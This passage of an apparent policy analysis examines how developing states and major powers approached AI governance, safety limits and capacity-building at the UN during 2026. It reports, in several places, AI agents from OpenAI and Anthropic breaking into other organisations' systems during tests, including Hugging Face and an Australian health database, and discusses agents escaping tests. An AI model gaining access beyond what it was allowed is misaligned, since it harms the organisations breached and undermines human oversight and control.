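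| Main conditions | Grants could depend on results | Few for open models, apart from their licences | Compliance with American export controls |
| Limits on AI itself | None specified; strategies should respect human rights | Security governance is one area of cooperation | None in the pro-growth approach; limits on who receives chips |

Neither the proposed fund nor the Chinese and American offers require recipients to agree to test models before release or to give up a dangerous use of AI. The United States sets the firmest limits, but these restrict who may have the technology rather than how they may use it. A government could therefore buy a full American package and use it for mass surveillance of its citizens without breaking the rule on where the chips may go, unless the controls also covered that use. The UN fund would be the natural place to tie assistance to safeguards, because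 both donors and recipients would sit on its steering committee. Guterres did not propose this, perhaps because the Group of 77 would have seen it as a new condition on aid.

### Display and delivery

Critics of the UN route can point to the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks the Compact's promises, where officials marked the request on AI financing "Completed" once Guterres had submitted his report. The request was only for a report, so completing it did not provide any money. According to Global Partners Digital, the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network, also said that the task force that came out of WSIS+20 lacked a serious framework. The South Centre asked in Geneva for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" instead of declarations.

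Guterres designed the fund with such complaints in mind, proposing public annual reports, independent evaluation and an end date. These rules are sensible, but no one can tell whether they work until the fund has money.

China's new organisation and the American joint statement can both be criticised for collecting many signatures before providing any computing power to a poor country. China has the better reply for now, because its companies' open models are already available to download and in use. American officials could reply that private investment will deliver more than any aid fund, which may well be true for Chile or Kazakhstan. That argument is much less convincing for the countries in tier 0, because, according to Guterres's analysis, investors have little reason to go there.

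## The General Assembly and Security Council debates of September 2026

In Geneva in July, the Group of 77 had answered questions about AI safety mainly by asking for help with building capacity. That answer was harder to give in September, when developing states had to respond to a safety question that others had chosen. Over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had reached other organisations' systems during tests, and the scientific panel published its brief on one of the break-ins just before the Assembly's annual debate. Finland and Norway were collecting signatures for limits on frontier AI, and France had put the risk of losing control of AI on the Security Council's agenda.

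### AI in the general debate

Every September, national leaders address the General Assembly on subjects of their choice. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of the 194 statements in 2026 mentioned AI, compared with statements by five delegations in 2022. ChatGPT explains much of the increase, since OpenAI released it two months after the 2022 debate.

At least about 60 of the 128 speakers who mentioned AI must have come from the Group of 77, since fewer than 70 of all speakers came from outside it. The count includes any mention of AI, from a warning about loss of control to a sentence about digital classrooms. It therefore shows that AI has become an ordinary subject for developing states, but it is little evidence of what they want done.

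Speakers disagreed about oversight of AI on the first day, 22 September. Secretary-General António Guterres called for work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Global Times reported that President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" and said his government would "encourage it, not rein it in". He also promised to watch the technology closely. President Macron wanted stronger oversight but acknowledged that a race to build frontier models had begun and said France intended to take part.

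Developing states have an economic reason to be wary of anything that slows AI down. A Reuters report on their demands, carried by Dunya News, cites a World Bank claim that AI could give developing countries a century's worth of development within a decade, and an International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimate that AI could add about 4 percent to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next ten years. If the IMF is right, a one-year delay would reduce the region's output by well under 1 percent. If the World Bank is right, the region would lose about ten years of ordinary development. But the gains the World Bank describes depend on electricity, connectivity and skills, which have little to do with how quickly companies release frontier models. Clinics, for example, could keep using current models even if the next generation were limited.

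### What eight developing states asked for

Eight members of the Group of 77, from Africa, Asia and the Caribbean, illustrate the range of requests that autumn. They include the Democratic Republic of Congo, one of the world's poorest countries, and Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, two of the richest.

| State | Occasion | Request | Kind of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Republic of Congo | Security Council, 23 September | A part in writing standards, and more than the role of a user | Voice and capacity |
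| Bangladesh | As chair of the Assembly's debate | Attention to who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who is accountable for harm | Voice, access and safeguards |
| Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, United Arab Emirates | Joint appeal, 21 September | Tests before release, shared incident reports, expertise in every region and a possible international institution | Safeguards and capacity |
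| Barbados | Summit in Bridgetown, 23 November | Power to cut off a foreign model, and payment from its developer for damage | Safeguards imposed by the buyer |

The eight are not a representative sample, since five are included only because their leaders signed an appeal about safety. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, was speaking as chair, so his four questions may not be his government's own programme. They do combine the two framings well. The first two concern the distribution of AI's benefits and the other two concern harm, and he did not suggest that either pair should be addressed first.

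None of these requests would halt AI development or cap how capable a model may become. The closest is a clause in the joint appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland. The appeal's signatories wanted UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Such a threshold might be a model's ability to break into a well-defended network without human help. The signatories did not say who would set the thresholds, who would measure a model against them, or what governments should do once they had met, so the appeal could lead to a pause or only to a meeting.

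Most of the five signatories had already supported safety measures at the UN for over two years. Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, though not Bahrain, were among the first sponsors of the American resolution of March 2024, which included a long list of safeguards. The summer's incidents may have made the five governments willing to ask for more, such as compulsory tests.

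### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

French foreign minister Jean-Noël Barrot chaired the Council's meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". He compared AI with the atom, which governments also had to regulate to gain its benefits and avoid the worst. The Chinese-language *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports him as saying that AI capabilities had to develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. This principle could be stricter than a testing rule, because it would mean slowing development whenever control fell behind. Barrot urged states to write common rules within the UN.

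British foreign secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council that the leaders of AI companies were saying nobody could leave it to them to prevent disaster, and that "they are right". He said the United Kingdom would put control of AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global safety standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press).

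Seven of the Council's fifteen members in 2026 belonged to the Group of 77: Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Liberia, Pakistan, Panama and Somalia. A resolution needs nine votes, so these developing states could together block any resolution, including a binding limit on frontier AI, without a veto.

Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the Congolese foreign minister, made the clearest equity argument. She objected to standards that developing countries had not helped to write and warned that technological change must not reproduce the economic imbalances of earlier decades. Her country has experienced those imbalances as an exporter of cobalt and tantalum for electronics that other countries design and sell. On this view, it could supply materials for the AI economy, buy the finished service and follow its rules without having shaped either.

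Wagner's argument is compatible with strong rules. A government that wants a part in writing standards presumably expects some standards to exist, which separates her position from the American one. But her argument would rule out a common way of making safety rules, in which a few countries with laboratories agree on a test and others adopt it later. That method is quicker, which matters if the risk is growing. Wagner's best reply is that governments have to enforce the rules, and they are less likely to enforce one written for another country's circumstances.

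The other six had no obvious common position on frontier AI. Bahrain had signed the appeal for compulsory testing two days earlier. Panama had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, in June. Pakistan and other states had complained in 2024 that the Pact for the Future should have had stronger language against coercive measures in technology. Liberia had been among the first sponsors of both the American and the Chinese resolutions. The Group of 77 can cover such differences with a common statement in Geneva, but in the Council each government would have to vote individually.

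### What the scientist and the executives wanted

France invited four outside speakers: Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Bengio said the agents had done things "that would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry, saying the race "is the product of choices" they make themselves. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also wanted licences for frontier AI. He had been unable to recommend such a measure in the panel's July report.

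Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports the executives' requests. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities, and for secure channels for governments and critical infrastructure operators to warn one another of new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to verify each other's commitments, and common tests for misuse and loss of control.

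Clément Delangue of Hugging Face came closest to the developing states' position. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about its unequal distribution, which could give attackers an advantage over defenders, and a few companies and countries an advantage over the rest. He proposed making it compulsory to share full agent traces, which record every step an agent takes. A bank in Accra could use a trace to check whether the same agent had tried to enter its own network, if it employed someone able to read the trace. He also wanted more open-source AI, which would benefit Hugging Face because its business is hosting open models.

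All four wanted a system for reporting AI incidents. Of their proposals, this would cost a developing country the least, because the country would mostly receive warnings. Common testing standards would protect a country that cannot test models itself, but OpenAI can pay for an expensive test much more easily than a new developer in Nairobi can. Applying the standards only to highly capable models would largely avoid that problem.

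### China, the United States and Russia

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, presented unequal access as a security problem. He said every country has the right to choose AI technology, products and services according to its own needs and the market. According to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he argued that exclusive "small circles" harm the development of smaller countries, split technical standards, make systems incompatible and create serious hidden dangers for global security. He also said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people.

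The argument has some merit. If American and Chinese systems follow different safety standards, a ministry that uses both has twice as much to check, and a warning about one may be useless to operators of the other. But the summer's break-ins did not result from incompatible standards, and free choice of supplier would not have prevented them. The argument also supports Chinese exports, because it applies to a government that wants to buy Chinese AI against American advice.

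On safety, Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with risks in AI itself and from its use, and wanted people to keep the final decision in military matters. He supported the UN as the main channel for AI governance, and in the same speech invited more countries to join the new organisation in Shanghai. The proposals Xinhua reported did not include compulsory tests before release or outside access to companies' models, either of which would also affect Chinese developers.

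Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said for the United States that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "constrain it with new global governance structure". He said dialogue in the Council and elsewhere could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". Instead, he offered access, telling allies and partners that the United States wanted them to share in the benefits. A developing state could accept this offer without testing anything. It would get the technology but have no say in how developers make it safe, the situation Wagner objected to.

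Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must control AI but wanted each state to decide on its own controls. He also said international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. This position protects each state's freedom to set its own policy, but it works poorly against an AI agent that attacks across a border, because the country under attack cannot regulate the company that built the agent.

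### Comparison with earlier Council meetings

The Council first met formally on AI in July 2023. Delegates debated the technology's risks and rewards and asked for an ethical and responsible governance framework, according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Digital Watch, a website on digital diplomacy, reports that at another meeting in December 2024, members broadly agreed on the need to close the digital divide and help developing countries build AI capacity, but disagreed on whether governance belonged in the UN or in smaller groups. In September 2025, their concerns included military misuse, digital inequality and the need for global rules, as CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence* reports.

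Wagner's main argument in 2026 would have fitted into any of these debates, and she apparently kept it as her main argument even though the subject had changed to loss of control. This is only modest evidence about developing members in general, because the accounts of the earlier meetings mostly summarise the Council as a whole, and Reuters quoted Wagner in an article about developing countries' demands. She may well have said more about safety than the article mentions.

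The British position changed more visibly. According to the United Nations, David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, told the Council in September 2025 that the only way forward was "resilience". A society becomes resilient by preparing for harm that it may not be able to prevent. A year later Miliband wanted global standards to make the development of AI safe in the first place. The change matters to developing states because each country has to build and pay for its own resilience, while a safety standard for frontier developers would mostly be an expense for a handful of companies.

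### The American-Chinese arrangement on incidents

While the Council was meeting, President Xi Jinping was on his way to Washington for a state visit. Borenstein and Peltz reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents".

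Such a mechanism could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing could mistake this for an attack by the American government unless it was warned. A quick notice could prevent retaliation, even though it would not stop the agent. It also requires far less trust than an inspection, so two rivals can agree on it.

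Other countries gain from this too, since a conflict between the United States and China would hurt all of them. But they cannot be sure that anyone will warn them about an agent in their own systems. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. A mechanism for incidents that threaten American or Chinese national security need not cover such a case, and Bangladesh or Zambia would be in a weaker position than Australia, a close American ally. The shared reporting that the Finnish and Norwegian appeal asked for would serve such countries better.

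The arrangement is also partly at odds with what both governments said in New York. The United States opposed global governance of AI but was willing to accept an international safety measure with China, its main rival. China criticised exclusive groups while negotiating with only the United States. However, a warning system between two powers, unlike a trade bloc, does not prevent other countries from trading.

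### The coalitions and the states outside them

The week's main coalition formed around the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which its signatories left open to other leaders. Besides the five members of the Group of 77, the signatories included non-members Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye. No Latin American, Caribbean or South Asian country signed, and neither did any least developed country. France and the United Kingdom did not sign either, although both argued for much the same in the Council, so not signing is weak evidence of opposition.

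The appeal partly answers Wagner's objection, because it would let all UN members take part in considering the new institution. But leaders who sign a finished text have less influence over it than those who drafted it. The British plan for the G20 has a worse version of this problem, because most developing states will not be present, even though South Africa and the African Union are members.

Macron brought together a further group in November. The declaration, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), cites both the Council meeting and the Finnish and Norwegian appeal. In it, governments, researchers and developers committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by shared technical standards and tools. The Dutch government published the same text as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). According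 to Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders signed. Including developers helps because they have the models that evaluators need to see. It also means that the companies help write the tests they will have to pass, while the governments of most developing countries have no part in writing them.

Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a think tank, told the Associated Press that the UN was not in the driver's seat on AI but "hasn't been kicked out of the car yet". The coalitions are faster than the UN because they can leave out governments that disagree, but they will need those governments later to turn their proposals into rules for everyone.

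### October to December 2026

The General Assembly seems not to have adopted a new resolution on frontier AI by early December. Apart from the appointment of new co-chairs for the Dialogue, the autumn's activity took place elsewhere. On 23 November, at the AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown, Guterres called on UN members to begin discussing the risk management framework he had mentioned in September. It would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models. It would also include support "so that every country can put them into practice", which is close to the condition that the Group of 77 had attached to safeguards in Geneva.

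The scientific panel had published a brief on capacity-building the day before. China had requested attention to the subject in February. The panel recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages to find out where they "fall short or are unsafe". Guterres said that the summit could help countries with such tests.

Guterres repeated his proposal in the Security Council on 24 November, asking for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He argued that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold the makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The comparison supports his case for accountability, but those industries have national regulators with trained inspectors, while many countries in his audience have nobody who could inspect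 an AI model.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, made the most specific demand from a developing country that autumn. In a public conversation with Guterres in Bridgetown, she agreed that a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models in an emergency. allAfrica reported her as saying that the buyer's ability to end the service "has to be a condition of the sale".

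The kill switch and liability deal with different dangers. A kill switch could stop a purchased system that malfunctioned in Barbados's hospitals, though the hospitals would then need a way to work without it. It would not stop an agent that attacked a Barbadian bank from servers in Virginia, because that agent would not depend on Barbados's access to the model. Liability would cover such an attack, but only afterwards and only if a court could make the company pay.

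Mottley's condition also depends on bargaining power. In a video message to the summit, Macron similarly proposed that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain access to markets. The European Union can make such a demand on behalf of about 450 million people. Barbados has fewer than 300,000, and a company could decide to give up sales there rather than accept the condition. Refusing would be harder if the whole Caribbean, or the African Union, asked for the same clause.

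## What limits on AI developing states accept, and on what terms

Developing states' views on restraint, meaning any accepted limit on developing, deploying, using or trading AI, depend heavily on the kind of limit and on who would have to comply. Mottley wanted Barbados to be able to cut off a foreign AI model in an emergency. Two months earlier, Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, had expressed a very different view, telling the General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Both countries belong to the Group of 77, whose agreed statements are compatible with both positions.

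Two statements that Uruguay delivered for the Group in New York in May 2026 come closest to a common position. Uruguay read them at preparatory sessions for the Geneva Dialogue. The 8 May session covered AI's wider implications and the AI divide, and the 13 May session covered safety and human rights.

### Five kinds of restraint

| Restraint | Who would mainly have to comply | Position of developing states |
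|---|---|---|
| Duties on large companies | Mostly American and Chinese developers | Support in general terms; a few states want compulsory tests |
| Limits on particular uses | Any government or company that uses AI | Support in principle; few name practices they would give up |
| Testing and standards that cost money to meet | Developers, importers and regulators everywhere | Acceptance on conditions |
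| Export controls | Sellers of chips, and the buyers they must refuse | Mild opposition from the Group; some members cooperate |
| Caps or pauses on frontier AI | A handful of developers | No common position; members disagree |

Duties on companies have the broadest support among developing states. On 8 May the Group of 77 said that voluntary approaches alone could not deal with systemic risks, and on 13 May it asked for stronger "accountability frameworks for the private sector and technology platforms". These statements come close to a call for binding rules, though the Group did not use the word "binding". The Group also may not have had frontier AI in mind, since it followed the passage on systemic risks with a list of discrimination, bias, exclusion and "other potential harms". A government could therefore support the passage while thinking only of harms such as unfair credit scores.

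In July the Group of 77 still called accountability essential, but did not mention companies or the weakness of voluntary approaches. It may have lacked time to cover everything, or wanted a friendlier tone while asking for money. Individual members differ more widely. Kenya and four others want compulsory tests before release, and Barbados wants developers to pay for damage. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised "limited liability for companies operating with AI agents", according to Jahangir and Hendrix. The Argentine and Barbadian policies would conflict if an agent run from Argentina emptied accounts at a bank in Barbados.

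Developing states also accept limits on particular uses, especially when each government can decide what the limit covers. Many of them sponsored the American resolution of 2024, which asks states to stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law. In May the Group complained about the misuse of AI for surveillance and manipulation, but named no practice to prohibit. Pakistan's defence minister was more specific. Speaking mainly about military AI, he told the Security Council in September 2025 that applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited", according to APP's *At United Nations, Pakistan pushes for UN Charter‘s oversight of Artificial Intelligence*. A ban on such military uses would also bind India, Pakistan's better-armed neighbour.

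The Group's conditions are clearest on testing and technical standards. It wants different countries' rules to be compatible, but said on 13 May that compatibility should not "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". The leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, raised a similar commercial concern at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, when they warned against standards that keep smaller companies and developing economies out of markets. *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (Cardoso, 2025) reported that the leaders' guidelines would shape the common BRICS stance in international forums.

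The worry is reasonable. A $100,000 safety certificate would hardly matter to a large American company, but it might cost a four-person company in Nairobi a year's salaries. Still, BRICS leaders asked for independent audits to detect bias, and the Group wanted AI to be "verifiable". Both accept testing but object to tests that others design and that their own companies and ministries have to pay for.

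Of the five restraints, the Group likes export controls least, and they are the only one that already denies technology to some of its members. On 8 May it said that measures restricting technology flows risk widening the AI divide and "must be carefully examined". This wording is cautious because it does not ask governments to lift the controls. In April the Group of 77 had also asked the Dialogue to discuss how unilateral coercive measures affect AI capacity. India was firmer in the Security Council, saying that access to technologies for development "must not be restricted". But most of the Group's members have never had a chip order refused, because they could not afford a large one, and several have joined the American supply-chain partnership.

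The Group has said almost nothing about caps and pauses. The idea became prominent in September 2026, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow down until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea without working out the details.

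Pakistan gave the most careful answer of any developing state to calls for pacing AI development. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his government took the calls seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A voluntary pause by companies could have that effect if they kept using their strongest models internally while everyone else waited. Argentina opposed any advance regulation of AI. Before the debate over pacing, BRICS leaders had called for prudence about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people can. But the danger they described was that a few actors would own it, and they hoped that research on it would speed up growth in developing economies.

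The AI safety summit in Bridgetown in November went a little further. Xinhua reported that Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Guterres wanted states to develop his risk management framework within a year. Neither amounts to a cap, and the participants' request does not commit any state, because the 250 or so participants included companies and researchers as well as governments.

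### The argument for help before limits

The Group has never set out its case as a formal argument. Its statements suggest one that runs roughly as follows:

1. Every country is owed the capacity to develop, use and govern AI, as a matter of fairness.
2. Limits that the world adopts while capacity is very unequal will preserve the inequality.
3. No country should have to accept rules that preserve an unfair inequality.
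4. Therefore, developing countries should receive transfers of money and technology, or exemptions, before they accept limits.

Developing states might be owed AI capacity for several reasons, which justify different amounts of it. One is that they contribute materials. The Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt, and South Africa's foreign minister connected Africa's minerals with its right to help write the rules. This is a good argument for better prices and more local processing, but it doesn't apply to countries that supply neither minerals nor data. Need applies more widely. If AI can make a poor clinic much better, withholding it is hard to justify, but the clinic needs electricity, staff and a reliable model, not a national laboratory that competes with OpenAI. Fairness is therefore a convincing argument for a minimum level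 of capacity, which was also the Advisory Body's aim, but a much weaker one for equality at the frontier.

Rich states would also dispute that help is owed. They have agreed to help, but only through voluntary funds and on mutually agreed terms. On 13 May the Group instead asked for technology transfer on "concessional and preferential terms", under which the owner would accept less than the market price. It is also harder to say who would owe this help, because the Group includes states such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which, in fairness, would seem to be donors too.

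Only some limits on AI preserve the gap between countries. Export controls do so almost by design, and expensive certification does so unintentionally. A ban on social scoring has no effect on who can train models. A cap on frontier AI could narrow the gap. Suppose the leading country can train models of size 100 and a follower can train models of size 1. A cap at 100 stops the leader and leaves the follower free to catch up. But if the cap is 20 and the leader may keep its existing models, the follower can never match them. A developing state therefore has more reason to ask what happens to existing models than to oppose caps altogether.

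The claim that no country should have to accept such rules is also too strong. A rule can be made unfairly and still leave a poor country better off than no rule would. Refusing it may also hurt people who owe nobody anything. If Zambia delayed a safety rule to put pressure on Washington, some of the harm would fall on Zambian patients or on a hospital in Malawi.

The Group of 77 has asked for help to come with AI rules, rather than before them. In January it said that discussions on AI governance "must be accompanied by" finance, capacity-building and technology transfer. On 13 May it said that talks about oversight and accountability would be "meaningful" only alongside practical steps to close the divides. Indonesia's position of "capacity before compliance" is stricter than either statement because it puts the help first. The difference matters in a negotiation because states can agree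 to rules and help at the same time, but a government that insists on closing the AI divide first could wait decades before agreeing to any rules.

Transfers and exemptions also affect safety differently. Money for a testing laboratory makes a country safer. An exemption saves it the cost of testing but leaves its people exposed to untested AI, and can attract companies that want to avoid rules elsewhere. The Global South Alliance calls this danger "ethics dumping", meaning trying out experimental AI in countries without regulation.

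### Harms that do not wait for capacity

The best objection to the Group's position is that some harms reach poor states whatever their capacity. An AI agent could break into banks in a country with no data centres, and a disease designed with the help of AI could spread there too. Poor countries may suffer more, since they have fewer security engineers and hospital beds. If so, they have the strongest interest in limits on AI where it is developed, and it makes little sense for them to delay those limits until they receive help.

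Supporters of the Group's position can reply that safety requires capacity. According to Xinhua, Mottley argued in Bridgetown that safety and inclusion are inseparable, and that a country unable to understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its own people. This is a strong argument, because someone has to notice when an AI agent has entered a bank's systems, preserve the evidence and warn others. An international rule that nobody can enforce in half the world will also leave criminals many places to operate from.

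But the reply justifies less than the Group asks for. It supports funding security engineers, inspectors and laboratories, but does not show that a country needs advanced chips or its own language model to be safe. It also does not justify delaying duties on frontier developers abroad, because those duties would protect a bank in Lilongwe even if Malawi had no AI regulator. The May statements do not separate duties on these developers from duties that developing states would have to carry out themselves.

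### A licence to train large models

Much depends on a country's circumstances. Suppose, for example, that an international agreement requires a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An American executive order of 2023, since revoked, set the same threshold for reporting. Under the agreement, developers must have outside experts test the model and must protect it from theft.

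An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in a well-run training job. One chip would need almost 8,000 years to reach the threshold, 1,000 chips would need about eight years, and 30,000 would need about three months. So the licence would affect only developers with very large clusters or much newer chips.

A state with no data centres would have little reason to object to licensing, because it has nothing to license. The main drawbacks would be getting new models later and perhaps paying more for them, in return for some protection from dangerous models that it could never have tested. But it could not check whether the licensed companies kept their promises. It might therefore ask for a vote in the licensing body and a right to be warned promptly, which are easy to grant, rather than for chips.

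A state that plans a national cluster of 1,000 chips is in a more awkward position. It could train models for farming or local languages without coming near the threshold. But as developers learn to do more with less computing power, regulators might lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which the same cluster could reach in about 290 days. The state would then need a licence from a body dominated by countries that already have theirs. Pakistan's warning about gatekeeping applies here. The body would probably also track large chip shipments, since it could not otherwise know who could train a large model, and buyers might see this as much like export control. Such a state could reasonably accept the rule if the criteria were public, if changes to the threshold needed its consent, and if a fund paid for the tests.

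The same problem would arise for countries that pool their resources. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University in Sweden, suggests that mid-sized economies could share computing power, energy, talent and data to jointly build competitive frontier models. Such a partnership would aim to cross the threshold, so its members would care a great deal about who issues licences.

The state with the most to lose may be one that trains no models and depends on foreign open-weight ones. It would not need a licence itself, but if the licensing body barred developers from publishing the weights of a powerful new model, the state could not download it. It could keep using the models it already has, which would gradually fall behind, or rent access to the new model from a company. Renting would expose it to the risks that AMC Insights describes for countries that adopt foreign frontier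 systems, including service restrictions and the withholding of the best capabilities. The state therefore has a real reason to ask for an exemption for open models, but that exemption would weaken the rule more than any other, because nobody can recall published weights.

All three states could describe their interests in terms of the AI divide and still vote differently. No developing country's government is known to have endorsed a licence of this kind, although Yoshua Bengio had proposed in the Security Council that frontier AI be licensed.

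### The right to peaceful nuclear technology

Comparisons with nuclear technology are common in debates on AI. According to the Stimson Center, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, told the Security Council in 2025 that nuclear weapons had been the UN's central concern at its founding and that it should now explore new governance structures for AI. For developing states, the more interesting part of nuclear law is Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to pursue disarmament, while the other parties gave up such weapons and accepted inspections. In return, Article IV confirmed their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and parties able to help others agreed to do so, especially in developing regions.

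Participants in the AI debates have drawn on this bargain mostly in general terms, as the Advisory Body did. BRICS leaders came close to the wording of Article IV when they wrote that all countries have the right to "benefit from, develop, and use AI". Pakistan has supported a Chinese joint statement on the right of all states to peaceful uses of science and technology (Permanent Mission of Pakistan to the UN in Geneva, *Statement by Pakistan on Thematic Debate on Other Disarmament Measures*). But the joint statement concerned technology in general, and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

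The precedent fits in one important respect, because governments wrote access and restraint into the same agreement and neither had to come first. But it does not quite match what the Group wants. The right in Article IV applies only "in conformity with" the ban on acquiring weapons, so a state has to accept the limit to claim the benefit. A developing state that cites Article IV for its right to AI should expect the reply that it must also accept inspectors.

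The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits the technology less well. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure how far a plant has enriched it, but a model's weights can be copied in minutes, and the same model may help people make both medicines and poisons. The line between peaceful and military use is disputed even for nuclear technology, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Iran and Western governments have argued for over twenty years about whether Article IV of the treaty covers such plants. Training a large model would raise the same question, and the line would be harder to see.

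Developing states also have reasons to dislike the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons more than half a century after it took effect. The treaty calls for "the fullest possible exchange" of peaceful nuclear technology, but exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts sales. A similar treaty on AI could leave the United States and China with the frontier models and other states with a right to AI technology that depends on what suppliers are willing to sell.

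### Differentiated responsibilities in climate law

Civil society groups from developing countries prefer a precedent from climate law. In its submission of 7 May, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked the Geneva meeting to recognise "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a basic norm of AI governance. Under this principle, from the 1992 UN climate convention, all states must protect the climate, but those that have caused more of the problem and have more means must do more. According to Dunya News, Guterres has also compared AI with climate, saying that developing countries should have an equal voice in both.

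The 1992 climate convention contains a condition similar to the Group's. Under Article 4, how far developing countries carry out their commitments "will depend on" whether rich countries provide the promised finance and technology. The Group's condition therefore has a precedent in a binding treaty. The 2015 Paris Agreement led to a more practical version, in which many developing countries divide their climate pledges into cuts they will make anyway and further cuts that depend on outside money. A government could do the same for AI, for example by giving up social scoring at once and promising a national testing laboratory if donors pay for it.

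If applied consistently, the principle would also mean strict duties for the leading AI countries now. It would not justify delaying rules for frontier developers until poorer countries catch up. In this respect, it supports stronger limits than the Group has requested.

Exemptions are more dangerous for AI than for the climate, however. Climate damage depends on total emissions, so a small country that keeps burning coal makes it only slightly worse. A single laboratory in an exempt country could, in principle, release a model that causes a disaster. Exemptions should therefore depend on what a developer is building rather than on where it is. Copying the 1992 climate convention's lists would also exempt one of the two countries with the strongest AI developers, because the convention treats China as a developing country.

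The record on climate finance is also discouraging. In 2009 rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for climate action by 2020, but by the OECD's count they reached that level two years late. In November 2026 the COP31 climate conference in Antalya ended without an overarching agreement, allAfrica (2026) reported. If developing states make safety rules depend on transfers, and those arrive as slowly as climate finance did, they may wait a long time for both.

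### Red lines from civil society

Some of the strongest demands for limits on AI come from organisations that also most firmly frame the AI divide as a matter of equity. The Global Digital Justice Forum wanted binding standards instead of voluntary safety commitments, compulsory risk assessments before high-risk systems go into use, and audits afterwards. It also wanted international public money for a "CERN for AI", a network of research centres in the global South, but it did not make the rules conditional on that funding.

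The Global South Alliance asked governments to agree on "AI red lines", meaning uses that are unacceptable because of their risks to human rights, democracy and society. It also wanted them to work out how a moratorium, or temporary ban, would operate. In a joint statement in July, republished by the African digital rights organisation CIPESA (2026), the two coalitions called for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk systems such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. By including sales, they covered the foreign suppliers that the American resolution of 2024 had largely left out. They also wanted a binding UN treaty on transnational corporations.

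These demands and the better-known call for red lines that scientists and AI developers issued in September 2025 both propose prohibitions, but they overlap less on the dangers. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reports that the call's more than 200 signatories cited engineered pandemics, mass unemployment and the growing difficulty of keeping AI under human control. The Global South Alliance criticised a "narrow focus on 'AI safety'" and wanted governance to start from existing harms, such as the exploitation of people who label data.

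The coalitions show that people can believe AI capacity is owed to the South and still want immediate and unconditional limits, so the belief alone does not lead to "capacity first". But the coalitions are not a good guide to what their governments would accept. A moratorium on biometric surveillance would take a tool away from many of those governments, and none of the Group's statements in 2026 requests one.

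### Public opinion

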